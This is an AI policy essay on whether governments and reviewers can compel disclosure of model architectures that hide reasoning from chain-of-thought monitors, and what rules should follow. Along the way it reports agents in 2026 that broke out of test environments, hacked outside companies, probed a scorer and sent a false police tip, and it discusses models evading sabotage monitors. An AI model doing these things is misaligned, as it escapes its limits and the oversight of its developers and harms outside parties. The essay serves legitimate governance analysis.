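California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with extra duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and describes how far outside evaluators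 were involved.

SB 53 does not require companies to disclose a model's architecture. Its rules on internal use come closest. A company's published framework must explain how the company manages the risk that a model it uses internally might get around human oversight, and the company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of internal risks, normally every three months. An honest summary would almost have to mention a design that made the model's reasoning much harder to read, but the company writes the summary and decides how much technical detail to include.

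Companies can remove trade secrets from the documents they publish under SB 53. They have to describe what kind of information they removed, justify the removal as far as they can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. An investigator could therefore find out later, with a court's help, what a company knew at the time. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, which is small compared with the EU's maximum for a large company.

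New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's law closely, and like that law, it doesn't require developers to disclose model architecture. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with the 15 days California usually allows, and creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An office with its own staff could learn which follow-up questions to ask, which may matter more than the difference between the two states' fines.

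#### Why the Hugging Face breach did not have to be reported

Goyal and colleagues explain that SB 53 requires developers to report only "critical safety incidents", a narrow category defined mostly in terms of death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophe. The threshold for a catastrophe is high, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The agents broke into another company's systems, but nobody was hurt.

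The last part of the definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception must materially increase catastrophic risk, and it doesn't count if it happens in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test when they attacked Hugging Face, and Goyal and colleagues treat the breach as not covered by the law.

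A regulator could argue that the exclusion does not apply, because the test asked the agents to hack assigned programs, not to deceive OpenAI or attack another company. The regulator would still have to show deception that materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, which would be hard because the agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the scorer worked.

A better rule would cover any serious unauthorised action by a model against people or systems outside the test, whether or not anyone was hurt. Aviation regulators likewise learn a great deal from near misses. California later sued OpenAI and cited the breach, so the state could act without a reporting duty, but SB 53 gave it no right to an early account from the company.

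### Federal testing and the White House Accord

The federal government mostly depends on companies' cooperation. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models under voluntary agreements. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that in May CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its existing ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISI concentrates on national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, which testers can often examine without knowing a model's architecture.

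That month the Trump administration was also considering an executive order on reviewing new models before release. One option would have put intelligence and cybersecurity officials in charge, but a bad review wouldn't necessarily have stopped the release. Hatheway objects that a review without consequences isn't meaningful oversight, and that companies shouldn't help design the system that reviews them. She is right that such a review would be limited, but it could still have some consequences. A government that knows about a dangerous model can warn power station operators or change its own purchases, even if it can't block the release.

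On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The Accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump described it as morally binding. A signatory that refused to show its auditor a model's architecture would face no penalty under the Accord. A signatory that falsely claimed in public to have complied might violate older laws against deceiving consumers or investors.

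Other older laws give American officials some power to compel disclosure. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can order companies to answer written questions even when it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In a lawsuit like California's, a judge can order a company to produce relevant design documents and forbid the other side from sharing them. Officials could use these powers to obtain details of a model's architecture, but someone has to decide to investigate, and getting documents through a lawsuit may take years.

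### A national register of models

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), the most direct proposal for recording architectures, proposes that national governments keep confidential databases of frontier models. Before releasing a model to the public, a developer would submit a high-level description of the model's architecture, along with its size, the computing power and data used to train it, its safety test results, and how the company protects it from theft. Twice a year, the developer would correct the entry or confirm that it was still accurate.

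Registers like this are common in other industries. The EU requires companies to register chemicals they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year. Under the US Federal Select Agent programme, laboratories that handle certain dangerous germs and toxins must register who has access to them, and inspectors check the information. McKernon and colleagues want a register with fewer requirements than most of these. It would mainly collect facts that developers already have, without setting safety standards or requiring a licence.

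Under the proposed registration rule, anyone who used a frontier model would have to verify that its developer had registered it, so an unregistered model would be hard to sell. Developers that failed to comply would also pay fines based on a percentage of their annual turnover. The arrangement is clever because customers would help catch evasion. However, it does nothing about models that have no customers, and the duty to register begins only before public release.

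The proposal also predates the dispute over looping, and a "high-level description" might not reveal whether a model uses looping. The register would be more useful if it included the facts that determine a model's opaque serial depth, which would fit on one page. A government could then notice several companies starting to move towards less readable reasoning, which no reviewer inside a single company would see.

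### Regulating developers instead of models

Most laws that apply only to certain models identify them by the computing power used to train them. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that this is a poor measure of danger. Its main example is o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics because it could think for longer before answering. The model would almost certainly have fallen below the 10²⁶-operation threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

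Training computation is also hard to define. It is unclear whether a developer should count a failed training run that it restarted, or the computing power another model used to write the training examples. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask what should happen if a model covered by the law helps discover a new architecture that the developer then uses to train a powerful model below the threshold. A regulator could answer these questions, but companies would have a reason to arrange their work around the answers, and states might answer them differently.

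Training computation is an even worse guide to hidden reasoning. Two models trained with similar amounts of it could differ enormously in opaque serial depth if one reasoned in internal states and the other did not. A threshold based on depth would distinguish them, but it would miss a dangerous model of ordinary design.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead apply the law to any company that spends more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computing power. They expect only five to ten companies to be involved in frontier development in the United States. The law could then cover a company's practices as a whole, including how it protects algorithmic secrets and whether an insider could sabotage its safety systems. American regulators already supervise banks and insurers this way, partly because risky financial products change faster than legislators can list them.

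Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach is the clearest way to close the gap for internal models. A company above the spending threshold would have to disclose information about every important model it was training, whether or not it planned a release. They don't propose specific duties, but a rule might require a quarterly list of every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, along with each model's depth. That technical threshold would only determine which models go on the list, so the law would still cover a company whose models fell just below it.

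This approach could miss a small company that built something dangerous on a modest budget, especially if a leaked architecture or a published model saved it most of the research. Legislators could cover that case by adding a rule for any model that showed a particular dangerous ability. California's law already combines model-based and company-based rules to some extent, since it starts with a model's training computation and adds duties according to the company's revenue.

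### Objections and replies

Legislation takes years, while an AI company can change a design in weeks. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 and gained its powers over general-purpose models only in 2026. However, broad terms help a law stay applicable as designs change, even though they make it vaguer. The word "architecture" covers a looped model like Astra as well as an ordinary one, without the act's drafters having had to foresee such a design. Article 53 also lets the Commission amend Annexes XI and XII as technology develops. It could therefore require companies to document opaque serial depth without a new act, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments objected.

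A shortage of experts is harder to fix with careful drafting. According to Hatheway, nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go into the private sector, and companies own nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power. A government that receives a thousand pages of documentation may have no one who can spot the important sentence. A few capable engineers would be enough for architecture, though, because calculating a model's depth is fairly quick.

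Governments can also hire outside experts, as the EU's rules allow, but the AI evaluators METR and Apollo would both have to declare contracts with AI companies. Those contracts wouldn't automatically exclude them under the EU's independence test, but the Commission may have to choose between an experienced reviewer with industry ties and an independent one who needs months to learn how frontier models work.

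Companies also fear that officials would leak their secrets. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality* reproduces the AI Act's requirement that everyone involved in applying the act protect trade secrets, including source code. Laws like this deter careless officials more than foreign spies. In 2015, the US government discovered that hackers had stolen background-check records on about 21.5 million people from its personnel office. A database of every frontier architecture would also be an attractive target.

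A company accused under the AI Act can also see the evidence in its file, which could include a rival's documents if the Commission relied on them. Under the July regulation, the company itself normally gets a redacted version, while a small number of its outside lawyers and technical experts can read the full documents under strict conditions. Any of them who go to work for a company in the same market within three years after the investigation ends must tell the Commission. The Commission can refuse access in exceptional cases where disclosure would do too much harm.

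Governments can reduce the risk of leaks by collecting less, for instance by inspecting a design on company premises and keeping only the depth figure. A national register wouldn't need a copy of the code. But if officials keep only that figure, they may be unable to reconstruct what they saw when a dispute arises a year later. The company should at least have to preserve the version that officials inspected.

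Politics can also undo a legal duty. In 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report large training runs and safety test results to the federal government. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in 2025. Hatheway notes that the White House issued another order in December 2025 to combat state regulation of AI. An executive order can't repeal state laws by itself, but the administration can challenge them in court, and Congress could override them. The EU amended its AI Act in July 2026, but the information powers described here remain.

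A statutory duty is harder to undo than a contract or an executive order, because a legislature has to change it in public. Relying on government is riskier if a law leads companies to stop working with private reviewers and politicians then repeal it.

A government's powers are also weaker against companies abroad. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) explains that the EU act can cover providers in other countries when people in the EU use their systems' output. Some companies try to hide who is responsible by dividing development and sales among several firms, but under the act responsibility depends on who controls the work. Trade secrecy claims also hinder enforcement. If a foreign company sells nothing in the EU and has no property there, the Commission has very little power over it.

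Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights and code, so governments often don't need to compel foreign companies to disclose architecture. Anyone can calculate the depth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, without asking its developer. Disclosure is harder to get from a foreign company that doesn't release its best models, and American private reviewers are unlikely to gain access to that company either.

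Even for the models they cover, laws that require disclosure at release will put employees under pressure to finish the report quickly, because companies rush to release new models. A report due every three months, whatever the release schedule, would give employees more time and could include internal models. But a company could introduce a new design the day after filing and not report it for three months. Requiring a brief notice before the first large training run with a new kind of architecture would help, and the company would already have the information it needed to write one.

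### What each instrument covers

| Instrument | Must the company disclose architecture? | To whom? | When? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation | Yes, but the level of detail is unclear | AI Office and national authorities | On request, for models the act covers | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU information for business customers | Yes, subject to trade secrets | Businesses that build on the model | When they intend to build on it | The same |
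| EU information request | Yes, if the Commission asks and needs it to assess compliance | The Commission | By the deadline in the request | The same, including for misleading answers |
| EU evaluation | Yes, if relevant, including source code and weights | The Commission and experts it appoints | When answers are insufficient or officials investigate a systemic risk | The same, and the Commission can seek the model's withdrawal |
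| California's SB 53 | No | The public, and a state office for internal risks | At release, and normally every three months for internal risks | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | The public and a state office | From 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| CAISI testing | Only if the company agrees | CAISI | By agreement | None |
| White House Accord | No legal duty | An external auditor, if the company chooses | No legal deadline | None |
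| Proposed national register | Yes, at a high level | The national government | Before public release, then confirmed twice a year | A percentage of annual turnover |
| Proposed regulation of developers | Depends on the duties legislators choose | Depends on the law | Could begin once a company passes a spending threshold | Depends on the law |

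## What should follow once an architecture is known

A reviewer can learn everything about a model's design and still have no way to stop the model. The EU's AI Act lets officials demand an explanation of a looped model but doesn't forbid such models, and a private reviewer can only tell people about them. Companies or governments need a rule before anyone can act on what they learn. The four main proposals differ in when the rule applies and who judges whether a company has met it.

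| Response | The rule | When it applies | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the design | No company trains a model that can do more than a fixed amount of consecutive reasoning outside readable text | Before training | Anyone who can calculate the depth |
| Performance test | No company uses a model, even internally, unless its monitors still catch the model when it tries to hide misbehaviour | After training, before use | Whoever runs the test |
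| Publication | A company may use any design, but must publish its policy and its evidence on monitorability | At regular intervals and when designs change | Outside scientists |
| Total research transparency | Participants show each other all their AI research, then ban whatever they agree is too dangerous | All the time | The participants together |

### A limit on the design

A rule of "no latent reasoning" is too vague for a contract or a statute, because every model does some reasoning between tokens. A limit on opaque serial depth is much more exact. In an online debate over how to write such a rule, one participant distinguished two dangers: a model's written reasoning may drift until people can't follow it, or a company may build a design with no upper limit on unreadable reasoning. The participant thought the unlimited design was less likely to become a problem, at perhaps 25%, but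 could become dangerous much faster. Such designs also have a precise mathematical definition, so drafters could specify exactly what a ban covers.

If the limit were 50,000 on Redwood Research's scale, the earlier example model, with 100 layers and a depth of 9,000, could loop its whole stack five times without exceeding it. A version that took 1,000 latent steps would have 180 times the permitted depth. The deepest open models, at about 17,000, would take more than five years to reach the limit at their recent rate of growth. But Geoffrey Irving doubted that depth limits achieve much unless they are very low, and a model with a depth of 45,000 might already do a worrying amount of hidden thinking.

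Hashim reports that some people would reject any sacrifice of monitorability for performance, however small, as "crossing the Rubicon". Ryan Greenblatt said that the news about Astra, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Daniel Kokotajlo told Jakub Pachocki that he would be worried even if OpenAI went no further, according to Fortune (2026).

A ban on all looping would be easy to remember but poorly matched to the danger, since it would forbid a 50-layer model that loops twice while allowing an ordinary 100-layer model of the same depth. Its supporters can reply that a simple limit is easier to maintain. Once a company has gone from one loop to two, it can describe a third as a small change, and its rivals can say they are only keeping up. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* calls this a race to the bottom, which others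 might continue even if OpenAI stopped. *Astra is hard to monitor* notes OpenAI's belief that the damage so far is minimal, but still supports preventing such a race "via rules if necessary".

The best argument for a limit on architecture is that it can take effect before training, when a company that gives up a design loses an idea and some experiments rather than a finished model and everything it spent on the training run.

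However, a limit that suits today's models may get in the way of continual learning, where a model keeps learning from its work after release. Companies want this feature, and a comment on *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* argues that it would push them towards neuralese, because any memory more advanced than a folder of written notes may consist of internal states, each computed from earlier ones. The depth of such a memory would grow with the amount of text the model had processed. If the example model passed a full-depth state from each token to the next across its whole context of 131,072 tokens, its depth would be about 1.2 billion. A company could obey the limit by keeping its agents' notes in English, but it would give up more by doing so as the alternative improved.

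Companies could agree among themselves to adopt a limit. Competition law makes rivals wary of promising each other not to use a technique, but thezvi, in *AI #188*, says the White House Accord gave the companies the go-ahead to meet and agree on safety standards. A state or a customer could still sue over such an agreement. The temptation to cheat is probably a bigger problem, because looping lets a smaller model perform like a larger one, and a company that secretly broke the agreement would spend less than its rivals.

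### A test of what monitors can catch

Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, would leave companies free to choose their designs and test the results. He also cares about readable reasoning and joined Korbak and colleagues in their 2025 warning. He thinks the most important argument in companies' reports on misalignment risk is that their models can't yet carry out sophisticated sabotage without getting caught. That argument depends heavily on reading the chain of thought. He thinks hidden reasoning is bad almost entirely because it could help a model get past such checks, so anyone who claims a new design won't have this effect should be able to demonstrate it.

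Under Hubinger's rule, a company could use a model internally only if the model failed to hide serious sabotage from a monitor of similar ability, even after testers had tried hard to bring out its skill at hiding. The monitor could use any technique the company uses in practice, including tools that read the model's internal states. The test measures the model's ability to hide sabotage, regardless of its inclination to do so. Hubinger would probably start with something weaker than a full ban, such as a joint statement by the companies.

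A company that failed could improve its monitors, or undo whatever had made the model harder to read. The rule would cover problems that a depth limit misses, such as an ordinary model whose notes had turned into gibberish. It would also cover models that had become good at thinking without notes. Another participant in the debate expected models to gain this ability as they grow, even if developers never put pressure on the chain of thought.

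Hubinger concedes that deciding how hard testers should push a model to evade monitors may be the trickiest part. If they push too little, a model that could evade monitors with some practice will pass. He thinks that training a model directly against the monitor would be too severe in the long run. He would aim for about as much pressure as the model would realistically meet in its normal training, but people could argue for a long time about how much that is.

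Even a perfect score would leave some doubt. If a monitor catches all of 100 independent attempts, the share it misses could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence:

1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

That figure also applies only to attempts like those in the test, with the monitor the testers used. One sceptic asked how anyone could still rely on monitoring after the summer's failures. OpenAI's agents had written their plans in readable text, and the company didn't stop them in time. The test would therefore need to use the monitor the company runs day to day, with the same budget and the same staff answering its alarms.

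### Whether evidence would come in time

The longest reply to Hubinger came from a supporter of design limits, who thought his proposal better than no commitment but doubted that companies would apply it well. By the time anyone can run the test, people have put months of work into the model and have strong reasons to release it. With each new model, a bad result would start an argument about whether the testers had tried too hard or whether the result applied to the company's real work. If the company said that better interpretability tools had fixed the problem, the supporter expected it to favour release every time.

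The critic also thought Hubinger's remedies would be harder to carry out than they sound. Going back to an older design means repeating the training run, which is extremely expensive. A company might instead do a little extra training to "fix" the model's monitorability, then argue about whether that was enough.

Another objection is that, even in a company with no such pressures, tests can cover only misbehaviour that someone has thought of. People who read a chain of thought sometimes notice things they weren't looking for, so a company that judged monitorability by tests alone would miss these things and overestimate its safety. The critic added that some people expect latent reasoning to make scheming itself more likely, which Hubinger's proposal doesn't address.

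The answer to the critic was that engineers are more likely to drop a technique from the next training run if they have clear proof that it makes models harder to monitor than if someone only predicts that it will. This is plausible, and it is a real weakness of early limits, because a company would have to give up a known benefit to avoid a harm that nobody has yet measured.

The critic agreed that proof would help but doubted it would arrive soon enough. A new design might make hidden reasoning improve faster from one model to the next without making the first model noticeably better at it. Suppose the first model is no better than an ordinary one, the gap widens by 2 points with each generation, and the test can't reliably detect a gap smaller than 5. Nobody would see the problem until the fourth model, when the gap reached 6 points. At six months a generation, the company would by then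 have spent a year and a half building its software and research around the design.

Testers might have even less time than that. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and thezvi's *AI #195* already listed GPT-6.2 Astra among the new models in November. An update may not involve a new design, but someone would have to check each time.

Much of this disagreement depends on the size of the change. A design that takes a thousand latent steps is so far outside the normal range that a company could recognise the danger from a diagram, and waiting for several generations of test results would be reckless. If depth only doubles, an ordinary model might have reached the same figure by adding layers, and a test would be a much better guide to the danger than the figure itself. The critic wanted to combine the limit with the test, because a limit would rule out the most tempting designs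 before anyone had spent money on them. That would reduce some of the reliance on the test and give interpretability researchers more time.

### Publication without a pass mark

The critic also suggested a milder rule under which companies would disclose how monitorable their internal models are. An outside reviewer might vouch for the methods and the unredacted results, but no score would block a model. Redwood Research's reporting scheme is similar and adds a published policy on risky designs.

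Removing the pass mark gives a company less reason to dispute the test method. It also allows tests that are too delicate to pass or fail a model on. For example, one team could deliberately train a fault into a model and see whether another team noticed. Some of this benefit would disappear if a poor result lost the company customers or led to a lawsuit, because its staff would then have a reason to dispute the method.

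Publication also lets people judge the same design differently in different settings. Delaney, Guest and Araujo, in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, expect chain-of-thought monitoring to become more important as people use AI where more is at stake. Less readable reasoning that hardly matters in a recipe assistant might be unacceptable in an agent that helps train its developer's next model. A single depth limit would treat both the same unless it included exceptions.

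The drawback is that nobody has to act on a disclosure, so a company could publish a frank and alarming report and then carry on with its plans. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes Greenblatt's reply to Pachocki's disclosure of Astra's approximate depth. Greenblatt called transparency about depth "great" and then explained why the figure didn't reassure him, but OpenAI didn't need his approval to release the model.

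### Letting everyone see the research

Plan A, from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, would open up the research before anyone agrees on the rules, reversing the usual order. Under this arms control deal, the United States and China would regulate frontier AI together, so that each could take its time without fearing that the other would race ahead. The central mechanism, as Ajeya Cotra describes it on Planned Obsolescence, is roughly that everyone could see anything an AI researcher could see, including training code and architecture designs, and could run any experiment a researcher could run. The model weights would stay locked away even from researchers, and customer data would stay private. If one participant disliked another's design, they would discuss it and might agree to ban it.

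Cotra bases her case for full access partly on her work on METR's Frontier Risk Report, for which she had to justify each question to the companies in advance. With full access, scientists could follow up anything that looked odd and discuss it with anyone from the first day. She argues that enforcement would become almost trivial, because people could look at what a company was doing.

Informed outsiders could also enforce rules that are too vague for an ordinary audit. Many companies have said they don't intend to put "too much training pressure" on their models' chains of thought, and several have reported training on them by accident. To enforce that promise, an auditor would first need a definition of "too much". Under Plan A, a large group of informed outsiders could object as soon as a company broke the spirit of the promise. Cotra thinks researchers at rival companies would be especially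 useful, because they have the most relevant expertise and the best incentives. Those researchers would have an incentive to find faults, but also to call a good design dangerous if a ban would slow down the leading company.

She also thinks total transparency would make it much harder for a company to train a secret loyalty into AI systems that governments and armies may come to depend on, a benefit that has little to do with readable reasoning.

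Cotra accepts that this would mean giving up nearly all of the companies' trade secrets and much of America's lead over China. Some of that lead comes from having more computing power, but Plan A would also regulate competition in computing power, so she expects that advantage to shrink too. A government that thinks its lead keeps it safe would be very unlikely to agree.

Total transparency could also temporarily worsen the problem with looping. A rival could start copying a dangerous design the day it appeared, while the participants might need weeks to negotiate a ban. To address this, they could agree that nobody may train a large model on a new design until the others have had time to object. This would amount to a temporary limit on every new design, not only deep ones.

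### Who answers for what a model does

In *Suspicious Minds* (Lawfare, 18 November 2026), Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter, who directs the research institute LawAI, give a legal reason for keeping models readable. They argue that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that advances in capability cannot come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise AI.

They open with the incidents of 2026, which affected far more than Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a software service, in May. Anthropic's agents ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a real police department. Google's Gemini broke out of a third party's testing environment and hacked several companies.

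O'Keefe and Winter write that this was the summer AI turned "guilty" and call the Hugging Face attack a "conspiracy". In human criminal law, guilt and conspiracy usually depend on what someone knew or intended. METR found evidence of motive in the chains of thought of OpenAI's agents, but a model that reasoned in internal states might leave very little such evidence.

Under English law, for example, there may be no one to hold responsible for what an AI system does. Huq's *When Autonomous AI Breaks the Law* describes a case imagined by the Law Commission of England and Wales, in which an AI system makes false statements to investors without the company's employees knowing. If the offence requires knowledge or recklessness and a prosecutor can't prove either, the company may escape criminal liability.

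A readable chain of thought could help a prosecutor, who could ask which employees had seen it and whether anyone had ignored a warning. If the architecture made the model's reasoning unreadable, employees could truthfully say they had no reasoning they could check. A court might decide that choosing such an architecture was itself reckless, but nobody could be sure beforehand. A legislature could settle the matter by making companies responsible for keeping their models monitorable.

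The Law Commission is more cautious about changing the law. According to Huq, it points out that the law doesn't impose liability for every harm, and that a robot's developer may not be negligent if the robot injures a child despite all reasonable precautions. The Commission thinks a gap in liability justifies reform only if it is unacceptable given the law's purpose. A gap seems harder to accept when a company created it by picking a cheaper design than when it results from an unavoidable accident.

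Readable reasoning could also help show whether an agent was trying to obey the law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues for designing AI agents to obey human laws, because lawless agents could threaten people's lives and liberty. Many laws treat deliberate acts differently from accidents, so anyone checking an agent's conduct would often need evidence of its reasons.

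That evidence is useless if the company has deleted it. LaRoche's *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (2026) points out that American state laws require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what evidence they must keep. Any of the four rules could also require developers to store agents' chains of thought for a fixed period, which would cost little.

### The case for permitting latent reasoning

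The savings from looping can benefit customers as well as the company. Moderate looping may also be no worse for safety than the alternative. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses that reusing the same weights makes a model slightly easier to monitor, because it restricts what the model can compute.

The more ambitious argument is that people will learn to read models' internal states, so models won't need to think in English. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, published an essay arguing that neural networks are much more legible than most researchers believe. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* describes his preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. He looked at each neuron's "poles", the patterns that push its value up or down. He estimated that nearly 90% of the poles have one main function, about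 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In an OpenAI project in 2023, he had judged only about 2% of neurons readable.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose. According to IBTimes UK, Cammarata himself calls the essay a working hypothesis, and a technical paper is still to come.

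Even if Cammarata is right about individual neurons, an overseer has to follow a whole line of reasoning. Suppose one step of a plan involves 20 poles, and each independently has a 90% chance of having one clear job. The chance that all 20 do is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. This is only a rough illustration, because real neurons aren't independent and an overseer may not need to understand every one. But it suggests why knowing what each neuron does may fall far short of making a plan readable.

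A model might be able to translate its own hidden reasoning. A comment on *How AI is learning to think in secret* argues that monitoring "Thinkish", the odd dialect some models develop in their written notes, isn't obviously hopeless. Perhaps another copy of the model could translate the notes, or developers could train a model to explain how the notes affect the answer. The commenter thinks the same might work for neuralese, but doesn't know how to train a model to give explanations that people can follow. A model that is hiding something might also give a false translation.

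These arguments support research on latent reasoning more strongly than they support using it in the most capable models now. A university team can study a small looped model, or one like COCONUT, without giving it access to a company's servers. Under Hubinger's test, a company could go ahead if it proved that the tools had become good enough. A design limit would need a way to allow this too, such as an expiry date or an exemption for companies whose monitors can read the internal states reliably. Otherwise it might keep models reasoning in English after the need for that had passed.

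### Where private disclosure is enough

Publication depends least on legislation. A company can voluntarily publish its policy on risky designs, and a reviewer under contract can confirm that the evidence behind it is genuine. This arrangement lasts only as long as the company is willing to report bad news about its own products, so a law would matter most for companies that are unwilling to do so.

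A company could also adopt Hubinger's test voluntarily, and private reviewers could run it if they had access to both the model and the monitors. This would be a real safeguard at a company that wanted to know whether its model passed. But if the model failed and the company used it anyway, the reviewers could only object. Making the result binding would take a law, or at least a contract with penalties that another party could enforce.

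Private disclosure could show whether companies were keeping to a design limit, but it probably couldn't make them keep to it. Few companies train frontier models, so they could plausibly agree on a numerical limit and let reviewers check it before each large training run. But every company that kept the agreement would make cheating more profitable for the others. A voluntary limit might last a few months, and would probably collapse at the first credible rumour that a company had broken it. It would still be worth having if governments used the time to pass a law.

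No set of private contracts could produce total research transparency. A company that opened its research while its rivals kept theirs secret would give away its main asset. Only governments could make all the companies open their research together, and the US and Chinese governments would each need some assurance that the other was doing the same.

For now, a reviewer who learned that a company's next model would take 1,000 latent steps could warn the company's executives and refuse to endorse its monitoring. If the contract allowed it, the reviewer could tell the public about the refusal, though perhaps not the reason.

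## Private review required by law

Several laws and proposals are meant to combine private reviewers' expertise with a government's power to act. The strongest versions would require AI companies to let in private experts, who would report their findings to officials.

Financial audits have worked roughly like this for decades. Private accountants examine the books of companies that sell shares to the public, the law requires those companies to cooperate, and a regulator can punish either the accountants or the companies.

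### How the combined model works

The full model has five steps:

1. A public body licenses reviewers after checking their skills and their independence from AI companies. It can also take the licence away.
2. The law makes each large developer admit a reviewer and show them whatever the review requires.
3. The law protects the company's secrets. For example, the company can make reviewers read documents on its premises without taking notes, and officials can refuse public requests for the report.
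4. The reviewer sends the findings to the public body as well as to the company.
5. The public body or a court decides on the consequences, such as a fine or an order to stop using a model.

Suppose a company's current model loops its layers twice, and its next one will take 1,000 latent steps. The reviewer asks for the design, and the company has to hand it over or pay a fine. The reviewer calculates the model's depth and reports that the company can no longer rely on reading the chain of thought. The agency then tells the company to find another safeguard or stop. The agency needs a few officials who can judge such a report, but it doesn't need enough staff to inspect every company itself.

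The result also depends on what the law requires the reviewer to judge. A compliance review checks whether a company follows its own safety policy, while an adequacy review checks whether that policy is good enough. A company whose policy doesn't cover architecture could pass a compliance review with any design.

### The laws and proposals

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify Illinois as the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The governor signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. It covers the same large developers as California's SB 53. From 1 January 2028, each must hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance with the act's rules on safety frameworks and risk reports. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", but the state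 doesn't license auditors, so the law lacks the first step of the model.

California chose a voluntary scheme in SB 813, which became law on 9 September, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Sen. Jerry McNerney's office says the law takes effect on 1 January and lets independent verification organisations assess AI systems under the direction of a state agency. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, the non-profit that has campaigned for such organisations, as the bill's source.

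An analysis for the California Assembly describes an earlier, more ambitious version of SB 813, under which a new state commission would have published two sets of standards, one for meeting California's legal requirements and a stricter one for substantially exceeding them. Under the voluntary scheme, a company that doesn't want a verifier to see its architecture can decline to be assessed without penalty, and there would then be no report. The main reason to ask for an assessment is probably that a good one might help a company win customers.

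AB 1405, a California bill introduced in 2025, would regulate AI auditors rather than developers. Auditors would have to enrol with the state, and people could report them for misconduct. This would make it easier to exclude dishonest auditors, but companies would still decide whether to hire an auditor and what to show them.

The most detailed American proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July. It went to two House committees that day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by 9 September. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need an annual compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending would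 also need a federally licensed verifier to assess whether their safeguards were adequate.

The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing their own audit rules on AI developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists Illinois's SB 315 among the laws the Act targets, so Congress could replace the Illinois audit before the first one takes place. One of the bill's supporters, quoted by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, prefers uniform rules to different rules in each state. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the federal rules, and the largest developers would then have up to a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier.

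Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would give private reviewers a smaller role. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August, argues that no healthy market for verifiers exists, so government examiners should do all the work at first. In the second phase, each developer would face two examinations for each type of risk, one by the government and one by an accredited verifier of its choice. In the third, the government would assign another verifier alongside the one the developer chose. Work would move to private verifiers only where the regulator certified that enough were available. Even then, the government would keep a share of the examinations and would always decide for itself whether a safety framework was adequate.

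| Design | Who picks and pays the reviewer | Is architecture within reach? | Who sees the report | What a failed review leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The company | If the auditor needs it to check compliance | The company sees it all; the state and public see a redacted copy | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million, if the attorney general proves a breach |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | The company | If the auditor needs it to check compliance | The company and the Commerce Department see it all; the public sees a redacted copy | Fines of up to $1 million a day for breaking its own framework |
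| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | The company picks a licensed verifier and would presumably pay | If the verifier needs it to judge the safeguards | The company and the Commerce Department see it all; the public sees a redacted copy | Published criticism, or an emergency order if a catastrophe is imminent |
| ARI framework | The government examines first; later the company picks one verifier and the government another, with fees passing through a public fund | Probably, under the duty to address loss of control | The government, which publishes combined findings | Government penalties, and a halt in extreme cases |

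### Whether a reviewer could demand the architecture

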